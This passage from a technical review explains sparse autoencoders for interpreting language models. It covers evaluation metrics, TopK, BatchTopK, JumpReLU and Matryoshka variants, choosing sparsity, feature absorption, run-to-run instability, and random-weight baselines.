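The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the gap between GPT-4's normal loss and its loss with the residual stream set to zero ("loss with zeros"). The result is much more modest when measured in compute, since GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

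Both figures describe the same loss. The first looks high because setting the residual stream to zero destroys nearly everything the model has computed about the text, and almost any reconstruction is better than that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original loss is 2 and the loss with zeros is 12, about what random guessing among 100,000 tokens would give. Recovering 98.2% then leaves a loss of 2.18, but a poor reconstruction with a loss of 3 would still score 90%. Language models improve slowly as compute increases, so even a gap of 0.18 can correspond to a tenfold difference in compute.

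Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with compute for this reason. The comparison still covers only one layer, and replacing several layers with reconstructions at once could do more damage.

### Probes, patterns and ablations

Prediction loss measures how much information the reconstruction keeps, but the individual latents could still be meaningless. Gao and colleagues therefore added three tests of the latents, mostly on GPT-2 small.

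The first test asks whether the autoencoder has latents for properties that people would expect to find. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a review is positive, which language a text is in, or whether a person is a journalist. For each task they fitted a probe to every latent separately. A probe is a small classifier, here one that estimates the probability of "yes" as

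p = σ(w zᵢ + b)

where zᵢ is the latent's pre-activation, w and b are fitted numbers, and σ converts any number into a probability. The score for the task is the cross-entropy loss of the best single latent, so lower is better.

Scores generally improved with n, though the procedure somewhat favours large autoencoders because it picks the best latent from a larger pool. As k increased, scores first improved and then worsened. Latents scored much better than individual coordinates of the residual stream. In the GPT-4 autoencoder, scores kept improving during training even though its training did not involve the tasks, and the relevant latents began to develop after about 10 billion tokens. The test is noisy and depends on people's guesses about which features a language model ought to have.

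Another test checks whether a simple description covers the cases where a latent is active and excludes those where it is not. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word 'stop'" has high recall because it covers all of these cases, but low precision because it also covers many uses of "stop" on which the latent is inactive. It still scored highly on an older automated metric that depends mostly on recall. The problem gets worse in larger autoencoders, whose latents are more specific.

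Measuring precision with a language model took too much computation, so they used Neuron to Graph, a less demanding method that describes a latent by short token patterns. It takes a passage that activates the latent and cuts words from the beginning, keeping the shortest ending that still activates it. It then replaces each remaining token with filler in turn and puts a wildcard in the pattern wherever the latent stays active. Results varied widely across latents. The patterns for one had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while those for another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. On average, latents were easier to describe with a larger n and a smaller k.

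They also combined this test with prediction loss by estimating each latent's value from its token patterns alone, decoding the result and giving it to GPT-2. GPT-2's predictions were better than those obtained from pairs of adjacent tokens, and they improved with larger and sparser autoencoders. However, token patterns describe latents only crudely, so a latent that fails this test could still have a clear meaning.

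The last test looks at effects. Gao and colleagues ablated one latent at a time and recorded the change in every token's logit at the current position and later ones, 16 positions in all. They put the changes into one long list v, after subtracting the median change at each position, and calculated

share affected = (‖v‖₁ / ‖v‖₂)² / (length of v)

If some entries change by the same amount and the rest do not change, this measure equals the fraction that changed. For (1, 1, 0, 0) it is (2/√2)²/4, or one half. Ablating a latent affected 10 to 14% of the logits by this measure, while ablating a single coordinate of the residual stream affected 60%, close to the 64% expected from random numbers. The latents' effects are much more concentrated, but 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is still about 5,000 tokens at each position.

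Increasing n generally made the effects sparser. Increasing k did too, until the trend reversed at k = 512. GPT-2 small's activations have only 768 dimensions, so with that many active latents the autoencoder can learn the directions along which activations vary most and use many of them on nearly every token. These latents were noticeably harder to interpret.

More latents therefore improved results on all three tests, but a small k worked better for token patterns and a larger k for probes and ablations. None of these tests shows that each GPT-4 latent has a single meaning. Some latents respond to the same concept in several languages, or to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But when Gao and colleagues looked at random passages that activated the latents, instead of the strongest examples, they found that a large fraction of the passages did not fit a single meaning. Later benchmarks,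 such as SAEBench, test more properties, yet McDougall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was still no consensus on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

### Covering more layers at lower cost

The large public releases of 2025 and 2026 used their compute to cover more layers and models, with much smaller dictionaries than the one for GPT-4. *Gemma Scope 2* covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and its largest autoencoders have about a million latents. The compute needed for each autoencoder matters more when a collection contains so many.

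Much of that cost comes from the encoder's dot products, one for every latent. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, reduce the number of dot products by building latents from pairs. The encoder computes two short lists of numbers, u and v, and each latent combines one entry from each:

z = √(uᵢvⱼ) if both are positive, and 0 otherwise

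The encoder uses eight dot products to compute two lists of four numbers, then produces 16 latents by pairing each number in one list with each number in the other. With many such groups, the encoder needed over 40% less computation, and explained variance fell by less than 1%. The tests used language models with about 2 billion parameters and autoencoders with at most 65,536 latents.

Training large autoencoders can also require a lot of storage. Researchers often save activations so that they can train several autoencoders on them, and 1.28 billion activations from one layer of Llama-3.1 8B take up 9.5 tebibytes. Koriagin and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and varied the number of distinct activations in the training data. For a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, using 20 million activations 64 times each gave almost the same explained variance as using 1.28 billion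 once, and reduced the storage to 153 gibibytes. Larger dictionaries needed more distinct activations, and storage fell by a factor of 8 to 64 across all their settings.

Each autoencoder was trained only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary randomly between runs. Training again on the same stored activations would not recover a feature that is missing from them. If tokens were independent, a feature that occurs on average once in 10 million tokens would have a 14% chance of being absent from a sample of 20 million. Its absence would hardly change the explained variance, which depends mostly on common features.

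## Choosing k and letting it vary between tokens

A TopK autoencoder uses the same number of latents for every token, regardless of how much information the activation contains. Gao and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of their method and would rather fix only the average. The autoencoder could then use few latents at the start of a text, where the language model has had almost nothing to process, and more where there is more to represent. Researchers still have to choose the average, and they have usually based it on how much reconstruction error they can accept, but work from 2025 suggests that a bad choice also makes the latents less accurate.

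### Sharing latents across a batch

Training processes tokens in batches, and Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, select latents from the whole batch at once. For a batch of B tokens, BatchTopK keeps the k × B largest values and sets the rest to zero. Take k = 2 and two tokens with these latent values:

first token: (5, 4, 3, 0.2)

second token: (1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1)

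TopK keeps two values for each token, 5 and 4 for the first and 1 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all eight values, 5, 4, 3 and 1, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one.

Suppose the decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and all eight values are exact. The squared error is then the sum of the squares of the dropped values. The total is 9.21 for TopK, almost all from dropping the 3, and 0.46 for BatchTopK, although the second token's error is higher under BatchTopK (0.42 instead of 0.17). BatchTopK keeps more latents for tokens with large values, so a token could get more latents merely because its activation vector is longer. Rescaling every activation vector to the same length, as Gao and colleagues do, removes that effect.

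If latents were still selected across a batch after training, a token's latents would depend on which other tokens were in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold. They take the smallest positive value kept in each batch and average it over many batches. In the example, that value is 1. If two other batches gave 0.8 and 0.9, the threshold would be 0.9, and the two tokens would keep three latents and one latent in any batch.

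Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with averages of 16, 32 and 64 active latents per token. BatchTopK generally had a lower squared error and did less damage to the language model's predictions. It activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. They did not test whether BatchTopK's latents were as interpretable as TopK's.

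BatchTopK still applies one cut-off to every token. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small extra network to estimate a suitable k for each input.

### A threshold for each latent

JumpReLU also lets the number of active latents vary, but it learns a separate threshold θ for each latent. For a pre-activation p, the latent's value is

JumpReLU(p) = p if p > θ, and 0 otherwise

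and training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents. The penalty counts latents without regard to their size, so it doesn't cause shrinkage. In the earlier example with pre-activations (2.1, 0.3, 1.7, −0.4, 0.9), thresholds of 1 would leave latents 1 and 3 active, as TopK did with k = 2. Lowering only latent 5's threshold to 0.8 would add latent 5.

The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in θ usually leaves the same latents active, so the gradient on a single token is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use the average loss over many tokens, which changes smoothly. Raising θ slightly turns the latent off on the few tokens where its pre-activation was just above θ. On each of these tokens, this lowers the sparsity penalty by λ and changes the squared error. θ should rise if λ is larger than the average increase in error, and fall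 if it is smaller.

To estimate this balance, training looks only at tokens whose pre-activation lies in a narrow window of width w around θ. For those tokens it uses the substitute derivatives

∂JumpReLU(p)/∂θ ≈ −θ/w

∂‖z‖₀/∂θ ≈ −1/w

and for all others it uses zero. Researchers call such a substitution a straight-through estimator. A very narrow window contains few tokens and gives noisy estimates, while a wide one gives biased estimates.

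As with the L1 penalty, λ determines the average L0 only indirectly. Finding a λ that gives the desired L0 therefore takes trial and error, which Bussmann and colleagues count as a drawback. To fix this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe replacing the penalty with λ(‖z‖₀/target − 1)², which is lowest when the number of active latents equals the target.

No method wins every comparison. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had lower squared error than JumpReLU and did less damage to the model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again had lower squared error, but JumpReLU did less damage to predictions except at an average of 16 active latents. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that BatchTopK preserved Gemma 2 2B's predictions best when L0 was below 100, followed by TopK and then JumpReLU. The three were about equal when L0 was between 100 and 500. Letting the number of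 active latents vary between tokens seems to help somewhat when few are active and to matter little otherwise.

### Changing k after training

Keeping more latents than in training does not reliably get more detail out of a TopK autoencoder. When Gao and colleagues tested trained autoencoders with other values of k, the reconstruction error fell steadily as k increased to slightly above its training value, then rose substantially. The effect on the language model's predictions was milder. The researchers describe this as a kind of overfitting to k.

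The likely reason is that a latent ranked below the top k gets no gradient from that token, so training does nothing to make its value there useful. In the example with five latents, going from k = 2 to k = 3 adds 0.9d₅ to the reconstruction. If d₅ has length 1, the squared error changes by

0.9² − 2(0.9)(ε·d₅)

which is negative only if ε·d₅ is greater than 0.45. At 0.5 the error falls by 0.09, but at 0.2 it rises by 0.45.

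Gao and colleagues' repair, Multi-TopK, trains the autoencoder at two levels of sparsity at once:

loss = L(k) + L(4k)/8

L(k) is the squared error when the autoencoder uses k latents. With k = 32, the autoencoder is also trained to reconstruct the input well from 128 latents. After this training, the error continued to fall as more latents were used, but the error at k itself was slightly higher.

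*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* tested replacing TopK with a fixed threshold after training, which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. When the average number was below the k used in training, the error was the same as with a fixed number. When it was above, the threshold gave a higher error, though training with Multi-TopK almost removed the difference. Letting the number vary therefore did not by itself improve an autoencoder trained with a fixed k, so BatchTopK's advantage probably comes from letting it vary during training.

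### What goes wrong when k is too small or too large

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a right value, the average number of features actually present, and that an autoencoder trained with another value learns the wrong directions. The right value is hard to identify from a graph of error against L0, where every L0 looks like a reasonable compromise. The paper begins with artificial activations whose features are known.

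Their smallest test used five features at right angles, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. One feature, A, tended to occur together with each of the others. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved the latents for the other four features towards A, even when the autoencoder started from the correct solution. When A tended to be absent if the others were present, those latents acquired a negative component of A. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

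A smaller case shows why mixing features in one latent can lower squared error. Features A and B are at right angles and have strength 1. A occurs alone on 40% of tokens and together with B on another 40%, neither occurs on the rest, and the autoencoder can use only one latent. A latent that points along A reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses B in the second, so its average error is 0.4. A latent that points along 0.6A + 0.4B represents neither feature correctly, but its error is 0.31 on the first group and 0.08 on the second, for an average of 0.15.

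Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general version for autoencoders without biases whose encoder and decoder share weights. If some tokens contain more than k features, a small step away from the correct dictionary lowers the average error, so training leaves the correct dictionary even if it starts there. With a fixed k, some tokens usually contain more than k features even when k equals the average number per token. This is another argument for letting k vary between tokens, although their experiments did not include plain TopK.

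A larger test used 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were affected most. The trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one built from the correct directions had 4.88 at the same L0, so anyone choosing between them by error and sparsity would have rejected the correct one.

With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures of features. When an autoencoder can use more latents than there are features present, several sets of directions can give similarly low error, so low error no longer identifies the correct set. Autoencoders whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training still learned the correct features, but those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

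### Searching for the right value

Nobody knows how many features a language model's activations contain, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. This similarity is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. If two latents are at right angles except that each has a component of 0.3 along the same third direction, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The average therefore rises when many latents contain part of the same common feature. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0.

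They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. The average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Scores on more than 100 probing tasks, which test how well a few latents identify known properties of a text, peaked at about the same L0. This agreement is encouraging because the similarity calculation doesn't use the probing tasks.

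The similarity measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best L0. In one layer of Gemma, the curve was almost flat over a wide range above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend also using probing where labelled data exist. The search also requires training a series of autoencoders. They tried to automate it by starting with a high L0 and lowering it during training, which worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

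The best value also depends on the autoencoder. On the artificial data with 50 features, the best L0 for an autoencoder with only 25 latents was about 7.6 instead of 11, because a smaller dictionary covers fewer of the features present. Within one autoencoder, a single cut-off may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to activate too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK on the probing tasks at high L0, perhaps because each of its latents has its own threshold.

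### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to find out whether a better reconstruction leads to better results on other tests. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, including ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000. Another type, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together. SAEBench has eight measures:

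| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text when it receives the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a latent's description to tell which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents identify a known property, such as a person's profession |
| Feature absorption | How often a general latent is inactive because a more specific one covers the case |
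| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier, as in the SHIFT procedure |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact |

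Better reconstruction did not reliably bring better scores on the other measures. At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight measures, although TopK and BatchTopK preserved the language model's predictions better. ReLU autoencoders were worst at preserving predictions, yet those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 scored best of any design when the probe could use only one latent. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but for most designs they made absorption worse and unwanted cues harder to remove.

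No single L0 was best on every measure. A low L0 often made latents easier to describe, while a higher one reduced absorption and improved reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

Some of these scores have since turned out to be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also co-wrote SAEBench and *Sparse but Wrong*, checked six measures, partly with 35 autoencoders trained on artificial data with known features. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect autoencoder built from the correct features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation scores with ten latents ablated did not correlate with how closely the learned directions matched the real ones. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when the test ablated 500 latents,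 which would mean that training made the autoencoder worse if the scores were reliable.

These are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka autoencoders did best, so the case for them now depends more on absorption, RAVEL and probing. The most reliable measure in the audit was a newer form of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five, though even it had trouble separating variants of the same design. The test that peaked near an L0 of 200 is closely related to this measure, so its peak deserves more weight than a peak on most other SAEBench measures.

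The recommended range of 50 to 150 and the estimate of about 200 both draw on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, so a difference between language models cannot explain the gap. Karvonen and colleagues were balancing several aims, including latents that are easy to describe, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso were looking for latents that match the model's features. A low L0 may be worth choosing to get latents that are easy to describe, but some of those latents could still be mixtures of features.

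### What the open collections use

Most researchers download autoencoders instead of training their own, so the choices in a few large collections affect many studies. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) uses JumpReLU. Its successor for Gemma 3, *Gemma Scope 2*, keeps JumpReLU and adds a version of Matryoshka training. McDougall and colleagues set L0 in *Gemma Scope 2* with a penalty on the squared distance from a target, and add a second penalty for latents that are active on too many tokens. Llama Scope, a collection for Llama 3.1 8B, also uses JumpReLU, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). Plain TopK is still used, for example in *Qwen-Scope*.

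Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of the open autoencoders listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, had an L0 below 100. *Gemma Scope 2* uses L0 targets of 10 and 100 for every layer, and of 10, 50 and 150 for four selected layers of each model. All of these are below the estimated best L0 of 200 for Gemma 2 2B. The best L0 may be different for the Gemma 3 models that *Gemma Scope 2* covers, but having several targets at least lets researchers check whether a finding holds at more than one L0.

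## What the autoencoder distorts and leaves out

An autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error and a sensible L0 even if its latents do not match the features the language model uses. Nobody has a list of a real model's features to compare the latents with, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They check whether a latent is active in every case its label covers, whether it reappears in a second training run, whether latents from an untrained network look equally good, and whether the model's output depends on the latent. They also study the part of each activation that the latents do not reconstruct.

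### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, several specific latents often replace one general latent. Researchers call this feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in a *Gemma Scope* autoencoder that had one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". A split like this does little harm, because the two latents together still cover the letter.

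Absorption is harder to notice. The general latent remains and seems to have a clear meaning, but it is inactive on some cases its label covers, because a more specific latent already contains the general feature.

An invented example shows why training produces this. Suppose the language model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and "snake" by a direction n, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "snake" is then s + n. An autoencoder with one latent for each feature needs two active latents to reconstruct it. If the "snake" latent instead has the direction (s + n)/√2 and the value √2, it reconstructs the activation exactly on its own. The "starts with S" latent then has to be zero on "snake", because otherwise the reconstruction would contain s twice. The encoder can do this with a single dot product. If the latent's encoder direction is s − n, its pre-activation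 is 1 on other words that start with S and 1 − 1 = 0 on "snake".

Both solutions reconstruct the input without error. With an L1 penalty, the penalty on "snake" is 2λ for the correct solution and about 1.41λ for the absorbing one. TopK has no such penalty, but the absorbing solution uses one fewer of the k positions, so the autoencoder can use that position to reconstruct something else. Either way, training favours the dictionary in which the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "snake". Absorption adds no error because "snake" never occurs without "starts with S". If it did, the merged latent would reconstruct those cases badly.

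Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty learned all four. When one feature could occur only with another, the latent for the more general feature became inactive wherever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's latent became a mixture of the two features' directions. The other two latents stayed correct. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

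To look for absorption in a real model, they used a spelling task, whose answers anyone can check. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe on the whole activation and compared it with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. No *Gemma Scope* autoencoder matched the probes.

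In one autoencoder for layer 3, latent 6510 responds to words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1). But it is inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction has about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity to the probe's direction, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal.

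Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent.

They then counted these cases, treating a word as absorbed if the probe gets its letter right, all the latents for that letter are inactive, and another latent that points partly along the probe's direction has by far the largest ablation effect. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including TopK autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B, and it was more common with larger dictionaries and lower L0. The count is probably too low, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the general latent is only weakly active. The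 method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt.

A latent may be inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers, and a label based on the passages that activate the first latent most strongly will not reveal those cases. This matters most when someone wants to use the latent as a detector, for example for deceptive behaviour.

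### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, changes the loss so that absorption no longer pays. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few thousand to reconstruct the activation without the rest. For Gemma 2 2B they used five nested dictionaries:

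loss = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₄₃₃₆‖² + ‖x − x̂₃₀₇₂₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Here x̂₂₀₄₈ is the reconstruction from only the first 2,048 latents, and the other subscripts follow the same pattern. In practice, the training loss also includes the usual auxiliary term for dead latents.

Suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "snake" is not. If the "starts with S" latent is active on "snake", the smallest dictionary misses only n and has a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the error is 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the loss for every nested dictionary without a "snake" latent, which usually outweighs the benefit of freeing one position. This discourages absorption only between groups, so two latents that enter at the same level can still absorb one another.

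With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka autoencoders and 0.49 for BatchTopK. On average, the Matryoshka autoencoders used one latent for each first letter, while BatchTopK used three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the female-words latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had a complete latent for female words and separate latents for individual names.

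Matryoshka training has moderate drawbacks. Explained variance fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. At higher L0, replacing Gemma's activations with the reconstructions harmed its predictions about as much as other designs' reconstructions did. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of larger dictionaries come from the training objective and are not fundamental. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training does not guarantee that the same useful latents reappear in another training run or at another L0.

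### Different runs, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same latents. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that matches latents one-to-one between the autoencoders to maximize their average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions and counted a latent as shared if both matchings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7.

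Two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,072 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. After seven more autoencoders were trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training raised the overlap, while more latents or a larger k lowered it. ReLU and Gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK, so the hard limit on active latents reduces consistency, which reconstruction error does not measure.

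The unshared latents were less interpretable on average, but many had good labels. One, with a label score of 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the second autoencoder was almost unrelated to it. A researcher who trains a single autoencoder will therefore miss features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder offers one useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

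A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the missing latents matter less than their number implies. It estimated for each latent the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. Latents with a high probability carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had weak individual effects and responded mostly to rare surface forms. Many of the unstable latents may also span the same subspace as latents in another run, but with different directions. Two autoencoders can represent a plane with two different sets of directions, so that no latent in one has a close match in the other, even though both sets reconstruct the same points. Gerasimov and colleagues found this in artificial data, where different runs learned the same subspace but not the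 same individual latents.

### A theory of stable features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that there is one correct set of features, which autoencoders recover step by step as they get larger. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions, called atoms, from a fixed list of M, and that the atoms are distinct enough for the sum to determine which ones are present and how strongly. If the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, a smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once.

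They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and might invent the single word "sidewalktree". That person would then need a second word, meaning "no sidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would require no more vocabulary and allow shorter descriptions.

Real autoencoders have fewer latents than there are atoms, so the main result concerns dictionaries that are too small. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms rarer than the m-th most common. A dictionary with m latents, trained with the right sparsity, approximately recovers every atom for which

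pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant. The most common atoms come first, and T(m) shrinks as m grows, so a larger dictionary keeps the atoms of a smaller one and adds rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a share proportional to i⁻², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as √m. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more.

The theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested with k-sparse autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 latents:

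| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many latents in a small autoencoder have matches in every larger one | Of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 73% and 69% (for two language models) had matches in all five larger sizes |
| Autoencoders trained on different texts share latents | 26 to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in data |
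| Large enough autoencoders have latents for both general features and their special cases | For word prefixes, places and species, average F1 at every level was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents |

The third prediction implies that a general latent lost through splitting should return in a larger dictionary. This happened for texts starting with "a". With 512 latents, one latent covered 88 to 100% of the cases for four two-letter prefixes such as "ab" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" covered only 24 to 39% of the cases for three of these prefixes, because separate latents combined "a" with each prefix. With 131,072 latents, a general latent again covered at least 93% of the cases for all four. However, k also rose from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. When Peng and colleagues set k to 128 for the smaller autoencoders too, the dip in coverage disappeared, so the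 splitting probably happened mainly because k was too low.

These results conflict less with those of Paulo and Belrose than they might seem to. About 70% of 4,096 latents is roughly 2,900, while 30% of 131,072 is roughly 39,000, so the number of stable latents can grow while their share of the dictionary falls, as expected from the theory. The two studies also used different matching criteria and very different activations. Peng and colleagues worked with embedding models (gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b), which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They name residual streams as a next step, so nobody yet knows whether the predictions hold for the token-by-token activations that circuits are built from.

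Tests on artificial data show that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance in activations while missing most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, of which 20 were active on average. They trained autoencoders with the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, all the designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

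When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK closely recovered only 3 of the 3,200, despite explaining about two thirds of the variance. This result is harder to explain. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that strictly limiting the number of active features on every token leaves fewer alternative solutions during training. This favours plain TopK, though the features in this test occurred independently, without the hierarchies that cause absorption.

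### Baselines with random weights

A latent's convincing label may reflect only patterns in the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with randomized weights. These models cannot predict text, so their activations contain no learned computation.

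They had a language model label 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model then saw passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the label whether the marks were in the right places. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. When, as a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. In the smallest models, trained networks scored higher than random ones, as Bricken and colleagues had found in their one-layer transformer.

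Even in a random network, the word "snake" starts from the same vector each time, and the random layers largely preserve that information. This may explain why an autoencoder can learn a latent for "snake" that a language model can label easily. Random layers may also make activations sparser, as Heap and colleagues observed in small artificial networks.

The latents of trained and random models still differed in a way that the scores did not show. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models this spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. It stayed low in random models, where each latent was active on one or a few tokens. They therefore claim only that a high average label score is no evidence of learned computation, not that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.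 A latent that responds to a concept across many different words is much stronger evidence than one that responds to a single word.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. One baseline kept the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their starting values at 0.8 or above. On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 160, a soft-frozen JumpReLU autoencoder explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training. A soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version, and matched or beat that version at editing facts about cities.

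The soft-frozen baseline still leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction. The fully frozen decoder explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, where full training gave 0.72 to 0.74, so learned directions evidently help with those two tasks. The versions differed least on probing. With an L0 of 225, a frozen BatchTopK decoder matched the trained one's accuracy of 0.70, since among tens of thousands of latents some will match a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict on autoencoders. Clearly beating these baselines would be better evidence that a new design finds real features than a high score alone.

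### What the error term contains

Circuit researchers keep the error term as a separate node, but they cannot interpret it as they would a latent. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits this error into the part that a linear function of the activation can predict and the rest.

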